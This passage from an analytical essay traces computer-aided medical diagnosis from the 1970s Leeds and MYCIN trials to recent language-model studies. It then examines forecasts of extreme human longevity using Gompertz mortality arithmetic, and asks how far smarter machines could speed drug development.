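Tim de Dombal, a surgeon at the University of Leeds, and his colleagues ran a much larger test. In 1971 they studied 304 patients who came to the General Infirmary with sudden abdominal pain. The program chose among seven diagnoses: appendicitis, five other conditions such as gallbladder inflammation and a perforated ulcer, and "non-specific" pain with no apparent cause. Nearly half the patients had non-specific pain. A registrar (a surgeon partway through specialist training) examined each patient, and the researchers entered his findings into the computer. They did not show the surgeons the program's diagnosis, so it could not affect the treatment.

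| Who made the diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|
| House surgeons, the most junior doctors (266 patients) | 72.2% |
| Registrars | 77.0% |
| The most senior doctor to see each patient | 79.6% |
| The program | 91.8% |

The program worked only from the registrars' own findings, yet it was right much more often than they were. The registrars had therefore collected enough information but combined it badly, as Card's experiment with the beans would lead one to expect.

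Just over half of the program's lead over the senior doctors came from non-specific pain, which it recognised in 136 of 149 patients, while the doctors recognised it in 117. Surgeons performed abdominal operations on more than twenty patients who turned out not to need them. If they had followed the program, they would have operated unnecessarily on six. They also took more than eight hours to decide to operate on six patients with appendicitis, none of whom the program would have delayed.

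The numbers in such a program have to come from patients' records. *Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain using "Estimates" Provided by Clinicians* (Leaper, Horrocks and colleagues, 1972) tested the Leeds program on 472 patients. The program did significantly better than the unaided doctors when it used frequencies from 600 earlier patients, but it did not have the same advantage when it used probabilities estimated by six clinicians. Card's habit of estimating odds from experience was therefore risky even for an expert.

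By the time the Leeds trial reached 552 patients, the doctors had also improved, which nobody had planned. At the start, 36% of inflamed appendices had burst before the surgeon reached them, and by the end only 4% had. After the trial closed in August 1972, the figures drifted back towards their old levels. Wilson, Horrocks and colleagues (1975), in *Simplified computer-aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, saw the same pattern with new staff, whose unaided accuracy rose from 73% to 84% in five months and slipped back when they no longer received the computer's results. A general improvement in surgery would not have reversed itself. The doctors were probably examining patients more carefully because the machine and its researchers were going to check their work.

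### Eight hospitals

The best evidence on whether such a program could help ordinary hospitals came from Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*. They installed small computers, mostly Commodore PETs and Apple IIes, in eight British hospitals, and compared 4,075 patients seen before the installation with 12,662 seen after. The first doctor to see the patient diagnosed correctly 45.6% of the time before and 65.3% after.

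Much of that gain did not need a computer. In four of the hospitals, some doctors received only a printed form listing what to ask and record, and their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.7%. Doctors who had both the form and the computer reached 64.8%, and those who also received regular reports on their own performance reached at least 68%. But forms do not always help. *Impact of Clinical Experience and Diagnostic Performance* (Laurell, Hansson and Gunnarsson, 2015) reports that when a Swedish hospital introduced a structured form without a computer program for 3,073 patients with abdominal pain, doctors were right 54% of the time, compared with 58% the year before. The British doctors may have gained less from the form than from working in a monitored project.

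Adams and colleagues also measured patient outcomes. The share of inflamed appendices that burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%, and errors that put a life at risk or delayed necessary surgery by a day fell from 0.9% to 0.2% of patients. Deaths fell from 1.20% to 0.92%, but that difference could easily have been due to chance. The drop in burst appendices was a real benefit to health, and a better result than any shown for the other programs of the period. But the hospitals had no comparison group treated at the same time, so some of the improvement may have had other causes.

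### Programs built from what specialists know

A program like the one in Leeds needs records of hundreds of patients with known diagnoses, and for most diseases nobody had collected them. In the 1970s researchers turned to expert systems, which draw conclusions from rules or facts supplied by specialists. MYCIN, written at Stanford University, chose antibiotics for infections of the blood and later for meningitis, an infection around the brain. Under a typical rule, an organism that takes up a standard dye called Gram's stain, is round and grows in chains is a streptococcus, with a certainty of 0.7. If another rule supports the same conclusion with a certainty of 0.4, MYCIN adds 0.4 of the remaining 0.3, which gives 0.82. Specialists supplied the certainties for the rules from their own judgement rather than from measured frequencies.

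MYCIN works backwards from its goal. It starts with the question of whether the patient has an infection that needs treatment, and looks for rules whose conclusions would answer it. It then looks for rules that would establish the conditions of those rules, and so on, asking the doctor for a fact when no rule can supply it.

Getting the rules out of the specialists was slow. *The melding of artificial intelligence and medicine*, a Stanford article from the mid-1980s, describes the group's weekly meetings, which lasted an hour and a half. One specialist brought in a patient's chart, and another, Stanley Cohen, asked him questions about it. Edward Shortliffe, then a second-year medical student, interrupted to ask why Cohen wanted to know. He turned the answers into rules, and the following week everyone laughed at what the program had done with the case. Until someone corrected the program,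 its questions could include whether a man was pregnant.

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, gave MYCIN, five Stanford specialists and three less experienced people written summaries of ten difficult meningitis cases and collected their prescriptions. Eight outside specialists then rated these prescriptions and the treatment each patient had actually received, without knowing who had prescribed what or that one prescriber was a computer program.

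| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Patients left without a drug that worked |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 | 1 |
| The hospital's actual treatment | 46 | 0 |
| Hospital resident | 36 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 | 3 |

The five Stanford specialists averaged 55.5% and MYCIN scored 65%. With only ten patients, MYCIN's lead of two ratings over the best specialist means little, but its performance was clearly closer to the specialists' than to the student's. It also used drugs sparingly, whereas the hospital's doctors had given two or three drugs to eight of the ten patients, and six of those eight needed one or none. The raters' standard was uncertain, since in one case four of them prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN had, and the other four rejected it as inadequate.

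MYCIN worked from a complete summary written by a physician who already knew that the patient had meningitis, whereas a doctor on a ward first has to gather the information and recognize the disease.

INTERNIST-1, from the University of Pittsburgh, addressed that earlier problem. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, describe a program that covered more than 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings and took 15 person-years to build. It gave each disease points for the findings the disease explained, and subtracted points for expected findings that were absent and for findings the disease left unexplained. For a patient with jaundice, small spider-shaped blood vessels on the skin and a particular abnormality in a liver sample, alcoholic hepatitis gets 4, 10 and 20 points. It loses 15 because the patient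 has no fever, which most people with the disease have, and 10 for one moderately important finding it cannot explain. The program compares the remaining 9 points with the totals for other diseases.

The program also had to recognise when a patient had two diseases at once. Suppose a patient has a fever, a cough, chest pain and a swollen toe, and that pneumonia explains the first three, bronchitis only the fever and cough, and gout only the toe. Pneumonia explains everything that bronchitis does, so the program treats the two as alternatives and tries to choose between them. Gout and pneumonia each explain something the other does not, so the patient may have both.

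Miller and colleagues tested INTERNIST-1 on 19 hard cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published as exercises for its readers. Of the patients' 43 diagnoses, the program got 17 right, the treating doctors 23, and the experts who discussed the cases for the journal 29. Miller and colleagues concluded that the program was not reliable enough for use in clinics. *Future File* (1983), a column in a newsletter for libertarian futurists, reported the scores accurately. The columnist then asked whether machines might one day make human labour unnecessary and bring the price of goods close to zero.

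### Schwartz's forecast

William Schwartz, a physician at Tufts University in Boston, made the most considered forecast of the period in *Medicine and the Computer* (1970), an article for other doctors in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. He expected computers to affect medicine mainly by adding to doctors' intellectual functions and "in some cases, largely replacing" them. He thought they would have an entirely new role in medicine by 2000, but warned of psychological, organisational, legal and economic problems.

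Schwartz revisited his forecast seventeen years later. In *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987) wrote that few, if any, programs were active as consultants to doctors. They still thought that useful ones might arrive by 2000, but not much sooner.

In the early 1990s ten specialists tested four diagnostic programs, one of them a descendant of INTERNIST-1, on 105 difficult cases they had written up. Depending on the program, the right diagnosis appeared somewhere in its list of suggestions in 52% to 71% of cases, and only 19% to 37% of the suggestions were relevant. Such a list may remind a doctor of something, but it falls short of the role Schwartz had described. Few doctors used such programs in 2000.

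### Why good results did not lead to wide use

The most ordinary obstacle was typing in each patient's details. When Adams and colleagues encouraged doctors to get an immediate result from the computer, the doctors used it themselves for 44.5% of patients, and a research assistant did the typing for another 30%. Most hospitals had no such assistant. PUFF, a program that interpreted breathing tests at a San Francisco hospital, largely avoided the problem because its data came from tests the laboratory already did. *Computer Chronicles Revisited 50*, an account of a 1985 television programme, reports that the laboratory doubled its number of patients in two years without hiring anyone.

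PUFF also had a narrow task. Mark Tuttle, a specialist in medical computing, said on the same programme that almost anything about a person who walks into an emergency room might be relevant, and that computers were useful only once somebody had ruled out nearly all of it. Widening a program's scope was hard because, as Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits explained, new rules interfere with old ones in unexpected ways. The person writing a rule must therefore consider how it will interact with every other rule, and a program with 500 rules has 124,750 pairs. They also pointed out that most successful rule-based programs were outside medicine, in tasks such as finding faults in telephone lines, where a mistake does less harm.

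A program that did well in one hospital could do worse in another. The Leeds program was right 91.8% of the time in 1971. In the eight-hospital trial, its successor was right in 68.2% of the cases that doctors ran through it, or just over 70% when the cases they had skipped as obvious were included. One reason is that junior doctors were now collecting the findings. Another is that hospitals see different patients. Non-specific pain accounted for 49% of patients in the 1971 trial, but 67% at Whipps Cross Hospital in London before the computer arrived. The starting odds of non-specific pain were therefore about 1 to 1 in Leeds and about 2 to 1 at Whipps Cross, so a program that kept the Leeds odds would diagnose serious disease too often at Whipps Cross. Warner and colleagues had expected the frequency of each disease to vary between hospitals, but had assumed that the frequency of symptoms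 within a disease would not. That assumption fails if doctors in different places look for a symptom in different ways.

Nobody knew who would be liable for a mistake. An emergency doctor on the 1985 programme called it a grey area, and according to the Stanford article, no court had yet ruled on it. A cautious hospital could avoid the risk by not buying the program.

Observers also blamed doctors' pride. Tuttle said that some doctors were proud of making a diagnosis from memory, while no engineer would boast of having designed a bridge in his head. Pride probably played some part, but doctors who had used the Leeds program gave a more practical reason. Of the 76 who answered a survey, 30% complained that it took too long when they were busy, while four disapproved of it on principle. About 94% thought that more hospitals should have it.

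### Diagnosis by AI in 2025 and 2026

Large language models removed several of these obstacles at once. They read ordinary notes, they cover the whole of medicine, and nobody has to write rules for them.

In June 2025 Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft reported testing a language model on the same series of published cases that Miller and colleagues had used for INTERNIST-1. Their system makes the model play a panel of doctors who suggest diagnoses, argue and decide which test to order next. It began each of 304 cases with a short description of the patient and had to ask for everything else, and the researchers charged it for every test. With OpenAI's o3 model, the system was right 80% of the time, at an average cost of about $2,400 a patient. A group of 21 American and British doctors working on some of the same cases were right 20% of the time, at nearly $3,000 a patient. The 20%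 understates what doctors can do at work, because the journal publishes these cases for their difficulty and the doctors were generalists who were not allowed to look anything up or ask a colleague. The model's 80% is still remarkable, particularly since it had to decide what to ask, which nobody required of MYCIN.

Google's AMIE, a language model trained for medical conversation, was tested in a setting closer to a consultation. Tao Tu and colleagues reported in *Nature* in April 2025 that actors playing patients had typed conversations with AMIE and with 20 primary care doctors, in 159 scenarios. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors', and specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures. However, doctors do not normally work by typing to strangers, and an actor with a script knows which symptoms matter.

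Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave about 1,300 members of the public written medical scenarios, in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. On their own, the language models named a relevant condition in about 95% of the scenarios. People who consulted the same models named one in about a third, no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home. They left out important details, or missed the right answer among several that the model offered. The models dated from 2024, and later ones ask better questions, but this is a new form of the old problem of data entry.

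A trial in Nairobi dealt with this problem by having the software read what the clinician was already typing. Robert Korom and colleagues at Penda Health, working with OpenAI, compared nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics in 2025. Some of the clinicians had a language model that checked their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records judged that these clinicians made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment than the others. When the clinics later asked patients whether they felt better, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the model said no, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that may be due to chance. Most people who visit a clinic recover whatever the clinician decides, so even a real benefit would be hard to detect this way.

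Breast screening has some of the strongest trial evidence. In Sweden, Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to have their X-rays read either by two radiologists or by one or two radiologists using an AI program. Radiologists using the program had 44% less reading work and found 29% more cancers. Finding more cancers does not in itself help anyone, since some would never have caused harm, so the researchers also counted cancers that came to light in the two years before the next screening, which are often the dangerous ones. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with the program and 1.76 without it, according to results published in *The Lancet* in January 2026. This is good evidence that the program did no worse, but weak evidence that it did better. It will take many more years to find out whether fewer women die of breast cancer.

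To help a patient, a correct diagnosis also has to change what the doctor does. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, a review that covers eleven studies of computer support, describes one program that helped doctors recognise hidden psychiatric illness but did not necessarily lead them to treat it. In another study, a computer identified a blocked bowel in one hour, while an X-ray method with about the same accuracy took 16, a delay that can matter a great deal to someone who needs surgery.

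### What was reasonable to expect

By 1972 there were good grounds for expecting a computer to match specialists on a well-defined problem with few possible diseases, plenty of records and a right answer that eventually became known. The Leeds trial is strong evidence for this.

There was much less evidence for a general diagnostic machine. INTERNIST-1, the first serious attempt, did worse than the doctors. Anyone who promised such a machine in 1970 was relying on methods that did not yet exist. Methods that worked on hard cases from every branch of medicine arrived about half a century later.

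By 1986, a fall in burst appendices gave some support to the promise that automatic diagnosis would make people healthier. But surgeons could already cure appendicitis, so finding it sooner was bound to help, whereas they could rarely cure pancreatic cancer, however quickly doctors recognised it.

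## Were there good grounds for expecting people to live to great ages?

In 1970 nobody had a treatment for ageing, whereas surgeons could cure appendicitis long before computers helped to diagnose it. Anyone who forecast lives of 150 or 200 years had to rely on laboratory research into why animals age, on expert opinion, or on the hope that curing one disease after another would greatly lengthen life.

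### What biologists knew

In 1935 Clive McCay and colleagues at Cornell University reported giving young rats enough vitamins and minerals but so few calories that the animals almost stopped growing. Two groups of underfed males lived for 820 and 894 days on average, while males that ate freely lived for 483. Underfed females lived hardly any longer than females that ate freely. Other laboratories later lengthened rodents' lives in similar ways. *Future Mortality Experience*, a paper on ageing research for actuaries, puts the gain in lifespan from simple diets or chemicals at 20% to 40%.

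These experiments were good evidence that an animal's lifespan is not fixed, but much weaker evidence about people. A rat lives for about three years, so a few extra months are a large share of its life and may keep it alive through a food shortage until it can breed. The same few months would be a tiny share of a human life. Even a gain of 20% to 40% would raise an average human life of 70 years to 84 to 98, far less than Keyes and Fresco promised. In two long American studies done later, underfed rhesus monkeys outlived the comparison monkeys at the University of Wisconsin but not at the National Institute on Aging, where the comparison monkeys ate healthier food than those in Wisconsin.

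In 1961 Leonard Hayflick and Paul Moorhead, working in Philadelphia, found that cells from human foetuses divided about 50 times in the laboratory and then stopped. Most biologists then believed that cells in a dish could divide forever, because the surgeon Alexis Carrel was thought to have kept chicken cells growing for decades. To check whether conditions in the dish caused the limit, Hayflick and Moorhead mixed male cells that had already divided many times with female cells that had divided only a few times. Both kinds lived in the same fluid, but after a while only female cells were left, which showed that the limit was in the cells themselves.

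People do not appear to die because their cells run out of divisions. One cell that doubles 50 times produces about a quadrillion cells, roughly thirty times as many as a human body contains, and cells from old people can still divide. Most brain and heart muscle cells hardly divide at all in adults, yet people die when these organs fail. Removing the limit on cell division could also be dangerous, because cancer cells divide without limit.

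Denham Harman, an American chemist who had retrained as a doctor, proposed in 1956 that ageing is caused by free radicals, which are molecules made highly reactive by an unpaired electron. The body produces them when it uses oxygen. Radiation also produces them, and Harman thought its effects resembled ageing. If he was right, antioxidants, which neutralise free radicals, should lengthen life. In his experiments, some strains of mice did live longer on average when he fed them antioxidants, but the longest-lived mice gained little. The antioxidants may have prevented some early deaths without slowing ageing. In a Finnish trial of more than 29,000 male smokers, published in 1994, those who took the antioxidant beta-carotene developed 18% more lung cancers than those who did not.

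*Future Mortality Experience* also makes a more ambitious argument. Animals of a given species lose their vigour at a very steady rate, which suggests that a "clock or clocks" control the process. Tampering with the clock might therefore delay every kind of decline at once. The biologist George Williams had given a reason to doubt this in 1957. If one organ regularly failed long before the others, natural selection would favour animals in which it lasted longer, until all the organs failed at about the same age. The decline would then look uniform even if each organ failed for a different reason and needed its own treatment.

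By the 1970s, it was reasonable to think that researchers might one day slow human ageing. None of this work supported specific predictions about how long people would live or when that would happen.

### What the RAND experts expected

Forecasters gave dates anyway. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes a survey of 82 people for the RAND Corporation. The group included 20 engineers, 17 physical scientists, 14 mathematicians and logicians, 12 economists and five writers. The list of professions has no category for doctors or biologists, although the writer Isaac Asimov, who took part, had a doctorate in biochemistry. Arthur C. Clarke and Dennis Gabor also took part. More than half of the 82 were RAND staff or consultants.

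This was a Delphi survey. Six panels of experts each received four questionnaires, about two months apart. Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each expert thought a development had an even chance of having happened. They then told the panel where opinion stood, asked people with unusual answers for their reasons, and invited everyone to reconsider. By the end, the range covering the middle half of the answers had typically shrunk to five eighths of its original width, though greater agreement didn't necessarily make the forecasts more accurate. One participant complained that the method let "a multitude of incompetent guessers" dilute the opinions of the real experts.

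Almost all members of the science panel agreed that "chemical control of the aging process" would happen and extend life by 50 years, but they disagreed on when. Their median date was somewhere between 2020 and 2100, since Gordon and Helmer included it among the developments with a median no later than 2100 and, in a list of 31 breakthroughs ordered by median date, placed it just after a direct link between the brain and a computer, which had a median of 2020.

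For highly intelligent machines the median was 1990, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1984 to 2000. This date depended heavily on the wording of the question. Gordon and Helmer first asked the automation panel when computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". They then asked about a machine that could score above 150 on standard IQ tests, and the median was 1995. It moved to 1990 once they explained that the machine only had to answer printed questions, by which point the panel was no longer forecasting anything like Good's ultraintelligent machine.

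Even the easier forecast was about three decades too early. In 2023 the psychologist Eka Roivainen gave ChatGPT most of the verbal part of a standard IQ test and calculated a score of 155. Gordon and Helmer had found that the date by which experts felt 90% sure of a development was typically 1.8 times as far away as the date by which they felt 50% sure. For a machine expected in 26 years, the 90% date would be 47 years away, in about 2011, which was also too early.

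The forecast for ageing has not clearly failed, because its median date may still be decades away. In RAND's own review of the survey, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, Bauman (2020) counts artificial organs and automatic translation among the successes and notes that nobody has yet controlled ageing. A related medical forecast did fail. The science panel's median date for general immunisation against bacterial and viral diseases was 1994, but a new virus killed millions of people from 2020 onwards.

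Three years after the survey, Helmer (1967), in *Prospects of Technological Progress*, told a conference in Tokyo that control of ageing had "a good chance" of arriving by 2000, at least twenty years before his panel's median date. He considered it "very probable" that intelligent machines would be working with scientists by then. He cited no new discovery about ageing to support the earlier date.

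### Fifteen halvings

The British actuary Benjamin Gompertz noticed in 1825 that an adult's risk of death rises exponentially with age. In modern populations it doubles about every eight years. If μ(*x*) is the yearly risk at age *x*, then

μ(*x*) = *R* × e^(α*x*),

where *R* sets the overall level of risk and α sets how steeply it rises. A doubling every eight years makes α about 0.087.

The risk of death doubles about every eight years of adult life. If medicine halved that risk at every adult age, a person of 80 would have the risk that a person of 72 had before, and the whole pattern of deaths would move about eight years later. Moving the typical age at death from 80 to 200 would take 15 halvings, which would divide the risk at each age by 32,768. If 5% of people aged 80 now die within a year, that figure would have to fall to about one in 650,000. American death rates at 80 have roughly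 halved since 1900, which is about one of the 15 halvings needed.

The calculation assumes that medicine can cut risk in the same proportion at every age, which has not happened so far. Gavrilova and Gavrilov (2025), in *The Compensation Effect of Mortality*, compared death rates in 251 countries and regions from 1980 to 2020. Where young adults had a lower risk of death, the risk rose more steeply with age, so populations with very different death rates in early adulthood had similar ones at a certain advanced age. In industrialised countries with good records, that age was 95 to 100, about the same as researchers had estimated more than three decades earlier, despite progress at younger ages.

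The calculation also extends Gompertz's law to ages that nobody has reached. Elisabetta Barbi and colleagues reported in 2018 that among Italians over 105 the yearly risk of death seemed to level off at about 50%. Other researchers attributed this to errors in recorded ages. If the risk did stay at that level from then on, cutting it about 100-fold would be enough for half of all adults to reach 200. This is far less than a 32,768-fold cut, but it is still nearly seven halvings.

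If accidents killed one person in 2,000 every year at every age, about 90% of people would still go 200 years without a fatal one.

In Gompertz's formula, cutting risk at all ages lowers *R*, while slowing ageing lowers α, so that the risk takes longer to double. The table starts with a group of people aged 30, half of whom would die by 80 under the eight-year rule.

| Change from age 30 onwards | Age by which half have died |
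|---|---|
| None | 80 |
| Risk halved at every age | 88 |
| Risk doubles every 16 years | 114 |
| Risk cut 32,768 times at every age | 200 |
| Risk doubles every 44 years | 200 |

Halving the rate of ageing adds 34 years, about four times as much as halving the risk of death. To reach 200, people would have to age about five and a half times more slowly. Nobody knows how to do that, but it is a single change, of the kind biologists were looking for when they talked about a clock.

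### What a cure for cancer would add

Good expected "the elimination of disease", and such optimism was common. According to *The Futurists*, a 1960s essay in Time, nearly all experts agreed that bacterial and viral diseases would be virtually gone by 2000, and probably arterial disease too.

The demographer Nathan Keyfitz (1977), in *What Difference Would It Make If Cancer Were Eradicated?*, calculated that ending cancer would add 2.265 years to the life expectancy of American men at the death rates of 1964. Cancer caused about 18% of American deaths when he wrote, but ending it would lengthen life by only 3%, because most people who avoided dying of cancer would be old enough to die of heart disease or something else before long. Keyfitz regarded his figure as an upper limit because he had assumed that people saved from cancer would be as healthy as others their age, when they would probably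 be less healthy.

Gompertz's law gives nearly the same answer. If a cure prevents a share *s* of deaths at every adult age, the gain in years is

8 × log₂(1/(1 − *s*)).

For a share of 18%, the gain is 2.3 years. The close match is partly luck, since cancer's share of deaths varies with age, but the formula is useful for estimating the effects of larger cures. Heart disease and cancer together now cause about 43% of American deaths, and ending both would add roughly six and a half years. Preventing nine in ten deaths at every adult age would add less than 27 years, bringing life expectancy in the United States to about 106.

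Older victories over disease had done much more because the victims were younger. A child saved from diphtheria might live another 60 years. Keyfitz measured the difference with a number called *H*, the percentage by which life expectancy rises when all death rates fall by 1%. If *l*(*a*) is the share of people who survive to age *a*, then

*H* = −∫ *l*(*a*) ln *l*(*a*) d*a* ÷ ∫ *l*(*a*) d*a*.

*H* would be zero if everyone died at exactly 75, and one half if the number of survivors fell in a straight line with age. For American men it dropped from 0.33 in 1930 to 0.21 in 1964, so the same percentage reduction in death rates raised life expectancy by a percentage about a third smaller. The contribution to *H* from infectious diseases other than tuberculosis and lung infections had fallen to a fourteenth of its earlier size. Keyfitz wrote that the remaining causes of death "crowd one on the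 other".

He suggested that cancer and heart disease might both result from the same ageing of the body's cells, in which case medicine should attack ageing itself. Harman later used the same reasoning to ask for research money in *A Major National Program Is Needed To Solve The Mysteries Of Aging*, arguing that work on separate diseases was becoming "progressively more futile".

Good could reply that he meant every disease, not just cancer. The formula does give an unlimited gain as the share of deaths prevented approaches 100%. But people who survived all the diseases that now kill 90-year-olds would go on ageing, and at 120 or 130 they might die of conditions that no doctor has seen. To eliminate every disease, medicine would therefore also have to stop ageing, the decline that makes old people vulnerable.

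### Are the gains slowing down?

Life expectancy has risen much more since the 1960s than that decade's flat figures suggested, mainly because fewer people die of heart disease and stroke. Researchers now disagree about whether the rise can continue at its old pace.

Jay Olshansky, a demographer at the University of Illinois, has argued since 1990 that life expectancy cannot keep rising at its earlier pace. In an October 2024 paper in *Nature Aging*, he and his colleagues found that gains had slowed since 1990 in the countries where people live longest. They thought it unlikely that more than 15% of women and 5% of men would reach 100 this century unless somebody finds a way to slow ageing. He states the same condition in an interview, *Longevity, Aging, and Life Expectancy*.

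Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, estimated average length of life by year of birth, using forecasts for years not yet lived. In the leading countries, the average rose by 0.46 years with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. If that had continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. Six forecasting methods instead gave gains of 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year from 1939 to 2000, and none predicted an average of 100 for any birth year in that range.

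Such forecasts can be too pessimistic. When Andrade and colleagues tested five of their methods on people born between 1919 and 1938, some predicted shorter lives than those people had. But the errors were generally too small to explain the whole slowdown, and over half of the slowdown came from deaths before the age of five, which are already on record. Child deaths in these countries are now so rare that preventing the rest would add very little to life expectancy. For Switzerland, the researchers also tried doubling the forecast pace of improvement at every age. The gain per birth year rose from 0.20 to 0.32 years, still well below the 0.52 of the earlier period.

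The evidence from Europe depends on which countries one counts. *Changing life expectancy in European countries 1990–2021* (2025) found slower gains in life expectancy after 2011 in every country it covered except Norway. *Analyzing Longevity Trends* (Lee, Tsui and Yon, 2024), which covered a longer period and a wider area, found that the average gain rose from 3.50 years between 1980 and 2000 to 5.08 years between 1999 and 2019. Its 50 countries include much of the former Soviet Union, where death rates rose sharply in the 1990s and later fell, so part of the faster gain was a recovery from that rise.

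*Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, a study from January 2026, gives reasons for optimism. Life expectancy is still rising in leading regions such as northern Italy and parts of Spain. In the 1960s, too, many people thought that progress had run out, just before treatment and prevention of heart disease improved. Forecasters have also set limits that people soon passed. In 1928 the American statistician Louis Dublin put the highest possible life expectancy at about 65 years, which women in New Zealand had already exceeded. This is a good reason not to declare that life expectancy will stop at 85 or 90, but it isn't evidence that the average could reach 150.

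### The record of 122 and the case for treating ageing

Nobody has broken Jeanne Calment's record of 122 years, although far more people reach 100 now than when she died. Blagosklonny (2021), in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, accepts that maximum lifespan is not increasing but denies that this shows a fixed limit. He argues that diets, genetic changes and the drug rapamycin have all extended maximum lifespan in animals, whereas doctors treat people for one disease at a time. The unbroken record is weak evidence of how long people could live with a treatment that nobody has yet received, but success in mice is also weak evidence that the treatment would work in people.

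Olshansky has a bet on the question with Steven Austad, a biologist who studies ageing. Discover's *Staying Alive* reports that each man agreed to put $150 into an investment fund, which will go to the winner's relatives in 2150. Austad wins if somebody has reached 150 in reasonable health.

Researchers on Austad's side have better experiments to cite than anyone had in 1970. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*, a 2025 essay, describes how silencing a single gene nearly doubled the lifespan of a worm. Other approaches remove worn-out cells that harm their neighbours, or reprogram old cells to behave like young ones. The worm result shows that one change can greatly extend an animal's life, a kind of evidence that Keyes and Fresco lacked. But the worm normally lives only a few weeks, and similar changes have lengthened the lives of mice by much less.

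Reprogramming can cause cancer if it takes a cell too far back towards its early state. In *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, also from 2025, a cancer biologist and colleagues doubt that anyone could hold back ageing throughout the body without serious side effects. In *Escape Velocity*, de Grey (2004) took the most optimistic position. Several leading researchers expected medicine to lengthen life by 30% at most. But he argued that even a modest first success could lead to far larger gains, because people who received the first treatment would live long enough to receive a better one, and so on.

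Under Gompertz's law, an adult's risk of death doubles about every eight years. To keep a person's risk from rising with age, medicine would have to cut the death rate at each age by about 8.3% every year for as long as the person lived. Since about 1970, death rates among old people in rich countries have usually fallen by 1% or 2% a year.

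## Would a more intelligent machine have been enough?

To cut death rates by 8.3% every year, medicine would need a constant supply of new treatments. Good expected machines to provide them, which assumes that medical research is slow mainly because researchers are not clever enough. The editor who added a note to Good's 1962 essay doubted this, because many of the best scientists had worked on psychical research for decades without decisive progress.

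Long human failure is weak evidence that a machine would fail too. Mathematicians tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, for more than 160 years before one of them did it with AI in November 2026. Hindustan Times' *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs* identifies him as a mathematician at Anthropic and the AI as the company's model Claude. The problem required only better thinking. Psychical research has probably failed because there is nothing to find, in which case no amount of intelligence would help. Curing a disease could be like either of these problems, or the disease could have a cure that nobody can recognise without years of experiments.

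### How much of the work is thinking?

Developing a drug takes 12 to 15 years on average, according to Wellcome's *Unlocking the potential of AI in drug discovery* (2023). Take a project of 15 years, in which some of the time goes on thinking and the rest on experiments, trials and waiting. If a machine speeds up only the thinking, the project takes this many years:

| Speed of thought | If thinking took 10 of the 15 years | If thinking took 3 of the 15 years |
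|---|---|---|
| Human | 15 | 15 |
| Ten times faster | 6 | 12.3 |
| Instantaneous | 5 | 12 |

Instantaneous thought would make the first project three times as fast and the second only a quarter faster. In both cases, a tenfold improvement in thinking speed brings most of the gain, so a machine far beyond human ability would finish only slightly sooner than a moderately fast one. Instantaneous thought could cut the project to a single month only if thinking accounted for 179 of its 180 months.

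Rentosertib gives an idea of how the time divides. It is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. Getting from the target to a molecule ready for formal safety tests took about 18 months, including some laboratory work, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*.

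The rest has taken much longer. In the first trial on people with the disease, each patient took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks, but *Preliminary Phase 2a readout for a novel drug* reports that recruitment began in April 2023 and the last patient's final visit was in August 2024. The researchers needed 71 patients and had to look for them at 21 sites across China. The final trial treated its first patient in September 2026, and its lead investigator, quoted by Insilico Medicine (2026), expects approval to take three to four years from the start of that trial if all goes well. Approval would then come between six and seven and a half years after the first patients were recruited. If the AI had finished its part in an afternoon, patients would get the drug at most 18 months sooner.

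### What research needs besides intelligence

Biologists lack many of the facts that a clever machine would have to reason from. The science writer Niko McCarty gives examples in *Levers for Biological Progress*. Hundreds of the roughly 4,400 protein-coding genes in *E. coli*, the most widely studied microbe, have no known function. Nobody can reliably predict whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in *E. coli* without testing it. When researchers deleted an important gene called Akt1 in mice, about 40% of the animals died as newborns and the rest seemed entirely normal.

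The most serious gap concerns the causes of disease. Daphne Koller, a computer scientist who founded the drug company insitro, argues that AI is getting good at designing drugs to fit their targets in the body, but that these are often the wrong targets. *AI in Drug R&D* (Shaywitz, 2026) summarises her evidence that drug companies concentrate on targets they already know. In 2024, 37 targets accounted for about a quarter of the drug-target pairs in development. Databases list more than a million molecules known to bind to something in the body, but only thousands of drugs are on the market.

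Biological processes limit how quickly researchers can learn new facts. Human cells divide about once a day, and copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells takes up to a week. Alzheimer's disease develops over decades. McCarty also quotes a laboratory head whose team spent six months finding out that a chemical from a rubber gasket was spoiling a reaction. A cleverer scientist might have suspected the gasket sooner, but somebody would still have had to notice the residue in the dish.

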